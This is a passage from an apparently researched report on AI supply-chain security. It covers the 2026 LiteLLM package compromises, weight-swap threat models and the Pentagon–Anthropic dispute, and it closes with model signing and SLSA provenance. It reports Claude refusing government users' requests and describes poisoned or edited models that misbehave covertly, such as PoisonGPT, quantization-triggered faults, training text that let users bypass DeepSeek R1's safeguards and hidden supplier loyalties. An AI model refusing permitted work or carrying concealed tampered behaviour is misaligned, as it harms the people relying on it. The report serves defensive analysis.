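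Trivy seems the most likely route into LiteLLM, though the evidence is mixed. Boost Security found no sign of the malicious Trivy version in the logs it sampled from LiteLLM's build system, but that version could have run in a job outside the sample. Boost Security also treats the attack as part of TeamPCP's campaign. PyPI's security team later concluded that the attackers had used a token stolen through Trivy, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*.

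In May, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package from Mistral, the French AI developer. Researchers at Aikido Security discovered it on May 11. The same campaign also hit more than 170 packages on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Mistral's package helps programs send requests to its models but doesn't contain their weights, so a malicious version could steal secrets from a customer's computer without changing the models. LiteLLM told its users that they weren't affected, because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using the package.

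### The LiteLLM attack of October 21, 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after the March attack. In *April Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer describe separate environments for different stages, so that a compromised scanner could no longer reach everything. The company also began replacing permanent publishing credentials with temporary ones, signing its Docker images and adding build records that users could check. These were sensible responses to an attack that had bypassed the release pipeline, but in October an attacker went through the pipeline itself.

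Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a mistake on May 27, when someone at the company put a settings file in a public repository without noticing that it contained a master key. The key gave access to an installation of LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an experimental system in which AI agents write code and propose changes to the company's software. Staff quickly spotted the error, removed the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but they never revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

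The agents needed access to GitHub to propose their changes. LiteLLM had given the platform a token belonging to the owner of its entire GitHub organization, instead of creating an account with narrow permissions. The token worked without the extra identity checks that GitHub normally requires for sensitive actions. On October 10, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform and took the token, which gave control of all the company's repositories.

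The table combines the times from The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) and LiteLLM's own account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 10, about 22:11 | The attacker uses LiteLLM's build system to steal two engineers' tokens, then deletes the records |
| October 21, 10:08 to 11:08 | The attacker overrides protections on the release settings and redirects the pipeline to another repository |
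| 11:39 | The pipeline publishes malicious version 1.107.0 on PyPI |
| 11:46 | Malicious Docker images follow |
| 11:53 | The attacker deletes records of the release |
| 12:06 | Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reports the attack |
| Shortly before 13:00 | LiteLLM's staff learn of the malicious release |
| 13:23 | PyPI quarantines the package |
| 14:20 | LiteLLM finishes removing or replacing the Docker images |

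The release settings specify which repository the pipeline builds from. The attacker created a repository whose address differed from the real one by a single hyphen, and tried to get approval to switch the pipeline to it through the normal process. This failed because LiteLLM limited who could approve changes to those settings. The attacker then used the owner's token to turn off the restriction and make the change directly.

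Publishing the release required one more approval. Normally an engineer starts a release, and a special account that works only from a particular device in LiteLLM's office approves it. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, allowing one engineer to start a release and any other engineer to approve it. The attacker already had two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

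As a result, LiteLLM's own pipeline, in the company's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious package. Each automated step worked as intended, but the pipeline started from the wrong source code. A reviewer of LiteLLM's real repository would again have found nothing wrong. Someone checking the release settings could have noticed the extra hyphen, and the build record might also have revealed it, depending on which repository was listed there.

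### Why several safeguards failed together

In its first incident report, LiteLLM said the attacker had overcome "multiple independent security controls" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The company's fuller analysis suggests the controls weren't very independent. The owner's token could override the restricted approvals, and it had also helped the attacker obtain the engineers' tokens. Wang acknowledges that the owner's token could also have been used to relax or remove the two-person rule.

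The old approval rule probably wouldn't have stopped the attack. Under it, the attacker would have had to disable the requirement for the office device, which would have left another suspicious entry in the logs. Wang believes the attacker used the two engineers' accounts to avoid that. But the attacker had already left suspicious entries by overriding the protections on the release settings, and nobody stopped the release. It was before dawn in California, where LiteLLM is based, and the malicious package appeared about half an hour after the last of those changes. One more entry probably wouldn't have helped unless it had set off an alarm that woke someone.

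An approval from the office device would have been a real barrier if the GitHub owner had been unable to remove the requirement. For example, a separate system could have held the publishing credential and released it only after that approval. This could delay an urgent fix when the device or its user isn't available.

LiteLLM finished repairing a critical flaw on October 6 and was under pressure to get its business customers to install the fix before attackers learned about the flaw (LiteLLM, 2026). The company now assumes that anyone can have an AI model compare a new public release with the old one and work out which flaw was repaired. For three weeks, it therefore built and published each release twice, once publicly and once in a private registry for those customers. During the same period, it also copied many more repairs than usual into older versions. Its release engineers spent most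 of their time on this work.

That explains why somebody reasonably wanted a faster approval process. But after having access for 11 days, the attacker struck in the same week that LiteLLM relaxed the rule, which may have been a coincidence. Either way, busy release periods are a poor time to loosen approvals, because staff are less likely to notice a release that shouldn't be there.

Outsiders again reported the attack first. Machluf did so 27 minutes after the package appeared, nearly an hour before LiteLLM's staff knew about it. PyPI quarantined the package after it had been on the registry for one hour and 44 minutes. The Docker images took almost an hour longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. An emergency procedure needs someone on duty who can withdraw a release, and ideally withdrawing one shouldn't require permission to publish.

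LiteLLM's first explanation of the break-in was also wrong. The company thought the attacker had found a developer's token in the logs of an internal server that was reachable from the internet. Two days after the attack, it published the account involving the old master key and left its earlier updates online with a warning. Early accounts of such incidents are often unreliable, particularly when the attacker has deleted records.

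### Damage and repairs

The cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the October package. The number of affected organizations is probably much smaller, because automated systems can download the same package many times. Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of publication, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run AI services at the victim's expense. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

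The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for a program that didn't use LiteLLM, so removing the package wasn't enough. The company told affected users to assume the attacker had stolen every credential the computer could reach, and to replace them all. Business customers who used the private release were unaffected.

LiteLLM locked its public registries and removed every account from its GitHub organization except one it was confident the attacker hadn't compromised. It then began revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers, including those it had no evidence the attacker had taken. This was disruptive but sensible, because one forgotten key had started the attack.

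The company replaced its image-signing key on October 23 and had switched to "keyless" signing by November 15. Keyless signing uses temporary keys tied to an identity, so there is no permanent key to steal. This is an improvement, but the October attacker didn't need to steal the signing key, because the pipeline automatically signed the malicious release.

LiteLLM moved its regular releases from Saturdays to Tuesday mornings, starting in the first week of November (*Release cadence changes and an LTS version pilot*, 2026). The company didn't present this as a response to the attack, but more staff should now be at work when a release goes out. The company also opened a permanent private registry on November 12. On November 23, LiteLLM announced that the security company Trail of Bits had helped it harden the software and that further fixes were coming.

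Australian police have charged two men alleged to belong to TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. The October attacker was still unidentified late that month, so it isn't clear whether the same people carried out both attacks.

### What carries over to model releases

None of these attacks is evidence that anyone altered an AI laboratory's weights. In the attacks on AI packages, the attackers mainly wanted credentials, or computing power in the Ultralytics attack. They can easily use or sell both within hours, whereas changing a model's answers is harder to make money from. Frequent attacks on packages therefore don't show that tampering with weights is frequent. But SolarWinds and XZ Utils show that some attackers will spend years preparing for a less immediate reward.

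The lessons about access apply most directly to AI models, because a developer that publishes weights also needs build machines, publishing credentials and people who approve releases. If one administrator can publish alone or cancel the two-person approval rule, the developer's other safeguards depend on that administrator's account. Logs have the same weakness if an administrator can delete them.

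AI agents make permissions harder to manage. In October, the system that ran LiteLLM's agents had far broader access than the agents needed, although the agents themselves didn't misbehave. An agent that only proposes code changes can have its own account, with access to a few repositories and no right to approve or publish anything. Setting this up takes extra work, and people are likely to skip it when they only want to see whether agents are useful. LiteLLM skipped it, and an outsider gained control of its releases through the experiment.

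Attacks on software can also affect the served system without changing the model's weights. For example, a gateway such as LiteLLM can alter requests on their way to the model. In July, two versions of LiteLLM did this by accident, moving some of the instructions in requests that Claude Code sent to Anthropic's models on Amazon's Bedrock service. The answers were still correct, but much of each request could no longer be reused from memory, and some customers' daily costs doubled or tripled.

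The methods used to detect malicious software don't work as well on AI models. Malicious software contains instructions that an expert or scanner can recognize, and security companies constantly examine new packages, which helped people catch the October release in less than half an hour. Nobody can tell by reading a model's weights that it will give bad advice on a particular subject. Even obvious faults can last a long time, as with the broken quantized files in Ollama's library.

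Comparing a release with its source is also harder for models. The LiteLLM team could check 20 old packages against its repository because the package and the source code contain much the same text. Even an outsider who can repeat a model's conversion can't check the original checkpoint this way, because repeating the training would cost too much and usually wouldn't give identical numbers. Developers can't easily recreate the checkpoint to find out whether somebody has changed it, so they have to protect and record it.

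Recovery depends on how users get the model. If a hosted service loads the wrong weights, the operator can restore the right ones for everyone at once, provided it notices. Removing a downloaded model from the registry, as with the LiteLLM package, doesn't remove it from people's computers. The developer has to reach users who may have renamed the file, quantized it or passed it on. Even with a list of customers and a fix ready for them, LiteLLM struggled to get everyone to update, so it kept its October fix private for a week longer than planned.

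## Who could swap or alter the weights, and has it happened?

Criminals have uploaded malicious model files to public registries, and researchers have shown that they could alter or replace models there. But there doesn't seem to be a publicly confirmed case of anyone secretly swapping the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Most writing about that danger assesses who would be able and willing to do it, which is useful for planning but is weaker evidence than an incident or a demonstration.

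### Public registries

The best-known demonstration is PoisonGPT. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The model's other answers hardly changed, and its accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by 0.1%. Mithril uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". Hugging Face later disabled the page.

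Mithril was building a product for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial interest in the problem. Its result is still convincing evidence that testing can miss an altered model, because an ordinary benchmark is very unlikely to include the one question whose answer somebody has changed. It's weaker evidence about how easily attackers could reach users, since a lookalike name only fools people who don't check it.

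An attacker who controls a model's official account can replace the weights there without creating a lookalike. In late 2023 Lasso Security found more than 1,500 working Hugging Face access tokens that people had left in public code. Some allowed changes to the official pages of widely used models, including Meta's Llama 2. Lasso warned the owners and changed nothing. In May 2024 Hugging Face reported an intrusion into Spaces, its service for hosting small applications. It suspected that someone had read secrets that users had stored there, and it revoked the access tokens among them. Neither case led to a report of altered weights.

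Abandoned account names are another weakness. When an owner gives up a name on Hugging Face, someone else may be able to register it, and programs that request a model by its old name can then get the new owner's file. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks showed in September 2025 that they could get their own model deployed this way through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. Google responded by scanning daily for models whose original owners had left. Users can avoid the problem if they request an exact version by its hash.

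Most of the real attacks on registries aimed to take over the user's computer, so it hardly mattered what answers the model gave or whether it worked at all. Attackers used some older model formats that can run code when a user loads the file. JFrog, a software security company, reported about 100 models containing such code on Hugging Face in February 2024, though some looked like researchers' experiments. A year later ReversingLabs found two that had got past Hugging Face's scanner. Hugging Face removed them within a day and improved the scanner.

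Hugging Face's main remedy is the safetensors format, which stores the weights without executable code. Hugging Face also runs a service that converts older files to this format and proposes the result to the model's owner. In February 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could hijack the service and send altered files to other owners under the service's name. The owners would still have had to accept the files, but many would probably have trusted a proposal from Hugging Face's own converter.

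Safetensors protects the user's computer from malicious code in a model file, but it doesn't protect against an edit like Mithril's, because the format stores altered weights as easily as the originals. Scanners don't protect against such edits either. In 2026 they missed the chat templates that Fogel and colleagues had altered, and an edit to the weights leaves even less for a scanner to detect.

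### Access inside a developer

Large AI companies keep their best models on their own systems, so swapping one would probably require an insider, or an intruder with an insider's access. Banerjee and Aarne think nation-states are the most likely attackers, because they have the motive and resources and have sabotaged other important technologies. They don't consider ordinary criminals a leading threat, because stealing weights or data pays better than altering a model.

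They regard poisoned training data as the main way to compromise a model. The final evaluation might detect poisoning, because the model is already compromised when testing begins, but it can't detect a swap made afterward. Banerjee and Aarne are also concerned about swaps, but they classify attackers by identity rather than by when those attackers have access. The table applies their analysis to the period between the final evaluation and deployment.

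| Who has access | What they could do after the final test | What would make it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Training staff | Put another checkpoint in place of the approved one | A signature on each approved checkpoint |
| Release engineers | Alter the weights during conversion or quantization | A colleague who repeats the step and compares hashes |
| Operations staff | Load other weights on the servers | Approval by several people, and hash checks on live servers |
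| Executives | Order an exception to the rules | Controls that no single person can override |
| AI agents with internal access | Any of these, if their permissions allow it | Narrow permissions and monitoring |

Junior staff are also a risk, because they work directly with the weights and attract less attention than executives. The law may not deter all of them. Banerjee and Aarne note that US espionage law clearly covers insiders who work for a foreign government. For other employees, prosecutors would probably rely on a computer-fraud law, but as far as Banerjee and Aarne know, nobody has yet applied it to someone who subverted a model through legitimate access.

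Developers can easily notice tampering such as adding random noise to the weights, because the model's predictions become worse than the results logged during training. A targeted edit can be harder to notice because, as PoisonGPT shows, it can leave overall performance almost unchanged. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that direct changes to weights are a lower priority because they leave clear traces, which is right for crude sabotage but not for edits like this. Comparing hashes would catch both kinds of tampering.

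Banerjee and Aarne want developers to require approval from several people, check hashes periodically and sign checkpoints. They also want developers to log who approved a deployment, what testing took place and how the model should behave. These logs should be tamper-proof, or at least tamper-evident, so that any edit or deletion leaves a trace.

Since conversion and quantization change the hash, the developer has to record each step and approve the hash of the final file. The approved hash also has to be stored where people who can change the servers can't edit it. Banerjee and Aarne would ideally run the check through a hardware-enforced channel, so that someone who controls the server's software can't fake the result.

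Verifying the training run is harder because the weights change at every step, so there is no fixed hash to compare with. A complete record would include the weights and training data at each step, which would be very difficult to store. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that many of their measures would slow down a company's work. A sensible developer could therefore start with the steps after training, when the weights should no longer be changing and a few checks cover a lot.

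### Why theft gets more attention

Banerjee and Aarne compare integrity with the two other traditional aims of information security, secrecy and availability. Companies already have strong reasons to keep their services available, since outages lose them money and customers. For secrecy, the research organization RAND had published a framework for protecting model weights from theft, but nobody had produced an equivalent for integrity.

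Companies may also have less incentive to protect a model's integrity than to prevent its theft. A stolen model can help a competitor at once, and the loss is easy to explain to a board. If someone secretly alters a model, the company may never find out, and its customers may suffer most of the harm. Banerjee and Aarne accept that companies want to protect their reputations, but doubt that market incentives will lead to enough research funding. They recommend that US intelligence agencies test AI companies' defenses and that the government's standards agency write voluntary security guidance. They also want a center where companies and agencies can share information about threats.

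The security policies that leading companies published in 2025 were also mainly about theft. That May, Anthropic introduced stricter protections that it said would make its weights harder to steal, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. Google DeepMind graded its security by how well it would stop people from taking weights out.

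Some of these measures also help against swaps, such as a two-person rule that covers replacing the weights as well as reading them. Limits on outgoing data don't help, because a swap brings data in or directs the servers to another file. At that level, Anthropic's 2025 commitment to stop attackers did not cover employees with access to the systems that process its weights. Such employees are very hard to stop, and they are also the best placed to make a swap. Companies revise these policies often, so their current rules may be stricter.

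### What the lack of reported swaps means

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI are already happening. Their example is a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text later let users get around the model's safeguards. A single outsider tampered with the model through its training data, without replacing any weights.

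The lack of reported swaps is more reassuring if a swap would be likely to become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a swap has happened at a leading company. If the public would hear about it 90% of the time, the lack of reports should cut that estimate to about 1%. If the public would hear about it 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 9%.

Users would probably notice a crude swap on a popular chatbot, because millions of them would be using the altered model. They noticed Grok's strange behavior within hours. A change that affects only one customer, or only one kind of question, would be harder to notice. Anthropic's engineers needed weeks to find faults that nobody was hiding, and someone who swaps a model would try to hide it. A company that did discover a swap might also keep quiet, for legal reasons or to avoid embarrassment. The lack of public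 reports is therefore good evidence that obvious swaps of major public models are rare, but poor evidence about narrow ones.

### The supplier as a risk

None of the measures above protects a customer from the developer itself. A developer can change a model's behavior before computing any hash, then sign the result. In 2026 the Pentagon, which the US administration calls the Department of War, argued that Anthropic posed this kind of risk.

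Anthropic supplied the Pentagon with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, on the condition that nobody used them for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, and in early March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon used two laws to do this, which is why two courts have ruled on the designation and reached opposite results.

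The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's argument changed. The Pentagon first warned, in a four-page memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it hands over a finished model and can't access, alter or shut down that model after deployment, or see what the Pentagon asks it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before approving it. The government then argued that the real danger was a future version that Anthropic had "poisoned".

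The Pentagon approves one fixed model and keeps it until it chooses to install another, so it can be much surer than most of Anthropic's customers that the model it tested is the one it uses. The remaining risk is that the supplier has hidden something in the new model that the Pentagon's tests don't find. This is technically possible, since behavioral audits can miss a narrowly planted loyalty even when they test the right model.

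However, the same is true of every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so only its distrust of Anthropic set Claude apart. The judge found no reason to believe that the company would sabotage its models. She also thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with that fear. Days before the designation, Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to use a law to force Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon. The day after the designation, a senior official wrote to the company that they were "very close" to a contract.

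According to Lawfare, the government also feared that Anthropic might have built in undisclosed guardrails to carry out its own view of morality, and that these could endanger soldiers and civilians. Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in the other case, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This concern applies even without sabotage, because a refusal that the supplier built in openly could also stop a model at a critical moment.

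A majority of the appeals court in Washington in effect accepted that Anthropic's influence over its models' behavior was a security risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the judges pointed to restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

The California order describes one case of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The judge found nothing to suggest malice. The case shows that the two versions can behave differently, so a government evaluation has to cover the version that government staff will use.

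| Issue | District court in California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Military procurement law on sabotage | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Did Anthropic pose a risk covered by the law? | No, because the law concerns covert sabotage and not open disputes over contracts | Yes, the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion |
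| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes, for publicly criticizing the government | No, the Pentagon acted over a contract term it considered essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |

The appeals court split 2-1. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later joined the majority, called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, called the designation "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of maliciousness. The majority held that balancing the risks was a matter for the president and the secretary of war.

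The California court's reasoning is more persuasive on the narrower question of tampering. Nobody presented evidence that Anthropic had altered a deployed model or planned to poison a new one, so the government's case on this point was an assessment of what Anthropic might do. But a customer can reasonably refuse to depend on a supplier whose restrictions it doesn't accept, and the California court agreed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The courts disagreed about whether the Pentagon could also exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

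On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In November, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because the court had reversed rulings that favored the government in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court also reverses this ruling, the Pentagon and its contractors remain barred from using Claude under the 2018 law, despite Anthropic's victory in California.

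## What do model signatures and build provenance prove?

A signature can show whether anyone has changed a model since its developer approved it, but it can't protect customers from a dishonest developer. Provenance adds a record of the build process and its inputs. Ordinary software projects adopted both before AI developers did. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that nothing on sites such as Kaggle and Hugging Face showed whether an uploaded model was the one its trainers had intended to publish.

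### How model signing works

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers all of a model's files together, whatever their type or size. Signing and checking a model takes five steps:

1. The developer's signing program computes a hash of every file in the package.
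2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest, which it writes in a standard form so that the same files always give the same manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the result in a separate file, leaving the model's own files unchanged.
4. If the developer uses a temporary key tied to an identity, the program also records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program checks the signature and the signer's identity, computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest.

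Suppose the imaginary model Larch consists of three files, and someone changes one word of the chat template before republishing the model. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c41… | 7c41… | Yes |
| Tokenizer | e09b… | e09b… | Yes |
| Chat template | 52fa… | b816… | No |

Changing the template makes the check fail for the whole model, even though nearly all of its 140 gigabytes are genuine. Whoever changed it can't make the check pass by putting the new hash in the manifest, because that would invalidate the developer's signature on the manifest. The same check would catch altered templates like those that passed Hugging Face's security scans, if the developer had signed the original and the user required that signature.

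If the developer signed each file separately, someone could combine genuine weights from one release with a genuine template from another, and every signature would pass. *Signing ML Artifacts*, a 2025 paper from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signed manifest partly for this reason. Because the manifest lists a hash for each file, a computer can also process several files at once, which saves time with large models. Reading Larch from a disk that delivers 2 gigabytes per second takes 70 seconds.

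The person who changed the template could also remove the developer's signature and sign the altered package themselves. The new signature would be valid, so the user has to know whose signature to expect. When a signer has used an identity instead of a stored key, the user has to give the OMS program the expected identity. Mithril Security could have signed its altered model as "EleuterAI", and the check would have protected only users who had specified EleutherAI as the expected signer.

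### Keys, identities and logs

Keyless signing, which LiteLLM adopted after the October attack, leaves no permanent key to steal. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for models, and the project recommends it as the default. The program that trains the model logs in under its own identity or a developer's, and Sigstore issues a certificate tied to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore stores the signature and certificate in its public log, and the developer uploads proof of the log entry with the model so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

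An employee who can run the company's signing program can release a model without approval and with a valid company signature, but the signature will appear in Sigstore's log. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents this is too strong, because the company has to watch the log and recognize an entry it didn't expect. A company can also run a private version of Sigstore, for example to avoid revealing unreleased models, but then outsiders can't watch the log.

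If a company signs a model only at publication, the signature also covers anything an insider changed after training. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the model as soon as it exists and again at publication. Users should check the signature after downloading and, ideally, again just before loading the model, since someone could change the file on disk in between.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model is true only if users refuse unsigned models. A distributor could change the weights and delete the signature, and a program that treats signatures as optional would load the altered model. Someone who legitimately quantizes Larch has to sign the new file as its producer, because the developer's signature no longer matches. Users then have to decide whether to trust that person too.

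### What the SLSA levels add

A signature on a finished file doesn't show how the file was made. SLSA is a specification for recording that process and grading how far others can trust the record. Version 1.2 has a track for source code and a track for builds, which has four levels.

| Build level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A provenance record, which may be unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong version |
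| 2 | A hosted build platform that writes and signs the record | Tampering after the build |
| 3 | A platform that isolates each build and keeps the signing key away from it | Tampering during the build |

A Level 1 record is easy to forge, but it still helps a team find its own mistakes. At Level 2, the build platform writes the record, so a person who only has the password for publishing packages can't produce a matching one. In March 2026, attackers uploaded two versions of LiteLLM directly to the Python registry. The registry could have rejected both if it had required a record from LiteLLM's build platform.

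At Level 3, the platform has to start each build in a fresh environment, prevent it from affecting later builds, and stop it from putting false entries in storage that other builds reuse. Khan and Stawinski found that PyTorch's build machines were running one job after another, which meant one job could affect later ones. According to SLSA, forging a Level 3 record is beyond the capabilities of most adversaries. But the Russian intelligence service behind the SolarWinds attack isn't a typical adversary, and under the specification, higher levels are only expected to make such an attack more difficult.

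The build track takes the source code as given. The source track, added in version 1.2, covers how a project creates and approves its code. At Level 1, the project uses a version control system, which stores each revision. Level 2 adds a reliable history and a record of how each revision was made. Level 3 requires the system to enforce the project's rules continuously, and Level 4 requires two trusted people to agree on each change. Level 4 might have stopped Jia Tan, but a project like XZ Utils, with a single volunteer, would struggle to reach it.

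### Comparing a record with expectations

A provenance record is useful only if somebody compares it with what it should contain. The table shows what this comparison could look like for a 4-bit version of Larch, using the main fields of SLSA's format.

| Field | In Larch's record | What the verifier expects |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The 4-bit file's name and hash | The hash of the file the user downloaded |
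| Builder | The build platform's identity | A platform the verifier trusts |
| Build type | The quantization procedure | The developer's usual procedure |
| External parameters | The repository with the conversion program, and the format Q4_K_M | The official repository and the advertised format |
| Resolved dependencies | Hashes of the 16-bit checkpoint and other inputs | The hash of the checkpoint the developer signed |
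| Run details | Run number, start and finish times | Nothing fixed, but useful when investigating a problem |

The verifier first checks that a trusted platform signed the record and that the subject's hash matches the file. It then compares the other fields with their expected values. A genuine record can fail this second check. SLSA gives the example of The Great Suspender, a browser extension whose new version did not come from the source code its publisher pointed to. An accurate record would have named the actual source, and anyone who compared it with the source the publisher pointed to would have noticed the mismatch.

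The developer can publish the expectations, or the verifier can accept the first release it sees and raise an alarm if a later one differs. The second method is easier but doesn't protect the first release. The registry can do the comparison when someone uploads a file, the user's software can do it before installation, and a company can do it on each of its servers before starting a program. For a hosted model, that last check would stop a server from loading weights that the approved process didn't produce.

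For models, the weak point is the list of dependencies. Even at Level 3, SLSA requires platforms to list every external parameter, but only to make their best effort to list every dependency. Larch's record lists the 16-bit checkpoint as a dependency, and that entry is the only link to the model that the developer tested. The developer could enter the checkpoint's hash as a parameter when starting the conversion, so that the platform would have to record it.

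SLSA also grades each artifact separately, so a high level for the 4-bit file doesn't apply to the checkpoint. Egashira and colleagues showed that an attacker can publish a model that misbehaves only after quantization. An honest volunteer could convert such a model on a Level 3 platform and get a flawless record, because the attacker tampered with the input, not the conversion.

### Training and quantization as builds

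Google's 2023 proposal for signing models came with a proof of concept for provenance, a public project that trained small image classifiers on GitHub's hosted build machines and produced signed SLSA records for them. The project showed that existing software tools can treat a model like any other build output. But a small classifier trains in minutes, while a model like Larch takes weeks or months to train on a large cluster of processors.

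Long training runs don't fit well with SLSA's definition of a build, which has fixed inputs and parameters and in which nobody is supposed to intervene after it starts. Engineers who train large models restart from an earlier checkpoint when machines fail, and they sometimes change settings or data partway through. One record for the whole run would leave out much of this. A developer could instead treat each stretch between two checkpoints as a separate build and link the records. The training data is often too large to copy for an auditor, but a record can still include its hash.

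Hosted build platforms rarely have enough processors to train a large model, so a build would have to pass the work to the developer's own cluster. SLSA allows this at Level 3, even if the platform doesn't control the cluster. The provenance record would then reliably show who started the training and with which settings, but not what happened on the cluster. A "Level 3" label on such a model would therefore be easy to misunderstand.

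The strongest check on a build record is to repeat the build. Under the SLSA specification, a build is reproducible if the same inputs always give bit-for-bit identical output, and verified reproducible if two or more independent platforms have confirmed this. Training usually isn't reproducible, because many processors add up numbers in an order that can vary between runs. This changes the rounding slightly, and the differences grow during training. SLSA doesn't require reproducible builds, so a trained model can still have a trustworthy record, but outsiders have to trust the platform that wrote it.

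Quantization is much easier to repeat. The best public evidence is that Patodiya exactly reproduced the weights of five broken files in Ollama's library, but that's a small sample, and all five came from a simple recipe that uses no sample text. To rebuild a calibrated file, someone needs the same sample text and settings, and probably the same version of the program. Methods that run on graphics processors may also give slightly different results on different hardware. A provenance record would help because it can list all of these inputs.

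A GGUF file contains more than weights, so someone who rebuilds one should compare the weights first and then check what else differs. Matching rebuilds are not necessarily independent confirmation, because SLSA warns that rebuilders running the same software can all fall victim to the same attack. Two people using the same compromised quantization program would get the same bad file and agree that it was correct.

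An exact match shows only that the conversion followed the recipe. Patodiya's rebuilt files were as broken as the published ones.

### The records a release would need

CoSAI divides signed claims about a model into three types. An integrity claim gives the model's hash. A provenance claim describes the process and inputs that produced the model. A property claim can cover anything else, such as a test score. Every claim names the person or system making it, so users can decide whose claims to believe. A developer would need at least four signed records to link a tested model to a served one.

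| Record | What it should contain | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approved checkpoint | Hashes of all its files | Tools exist, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its catalog |
| Each conversion | Hashes of the input and output, the program and its settings | SLSA's format can hold this; in September 2025, support in the OMS tools was still planned |
| Evaluation result | Hash of the tested model, the setup, the test and the score | Possible as a property claim, but system cards usually give only a model name |
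| Deployment configuration | Hashes of the weights, chat template, system prompt and filters, plus the engine and sampling settings | Replicate identifies deployments by hash, but no company that Abraham and Bucknall scored lets outsiders match a response to a tested artifact |

Suppose a tester signs a statement that the model with hash A refuses 99% of harmful requests. A conversion record shows that the developer turned A into a 4-bit model with hash B, and the deployment record lists B. Anyone who reads all three can see that the served model came from the tested one and that the signed test doesn't cover the served model. Without the records, both models are called "Larch", and a reader can't tell that the tested model and the served model are different.

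If the tester then evaluates B with the production system prompt, the records match until the developer next changes the prompt. Developers change prompts often, so their release software would have to produce these records automatically. A developer can keep the prompt confidential by publishing its hash and showing the text only to an auditor. All of this can be done with existing cryptography, but the safety team, the release engineers and any outside testers would have to use the same identifiers, which they mostly don't do now.

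A signed test result can still be wrong. CoSAI says users should trust a signer less after a false claim, but someone has to discover that the claim is false first. The signature makes it harder for the signer to deny having made the claim. A result signed by an outside tester is more credible than one signed by the developer, because the tester has less to gain from a good score.

### Who signs models

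Since March 2025, NVIDIA has put an OMS signature on every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to a CoSAI paper. The paper calls NGC the first major model hub to do this at scale and describes the change to NVIDIA's publishing process as seamless. An NVIDIA employee was one of the paper's editors, so this is partly the company's own account. Signatures protect users only if someone checks them, and the paper gives no figures for how many users do.

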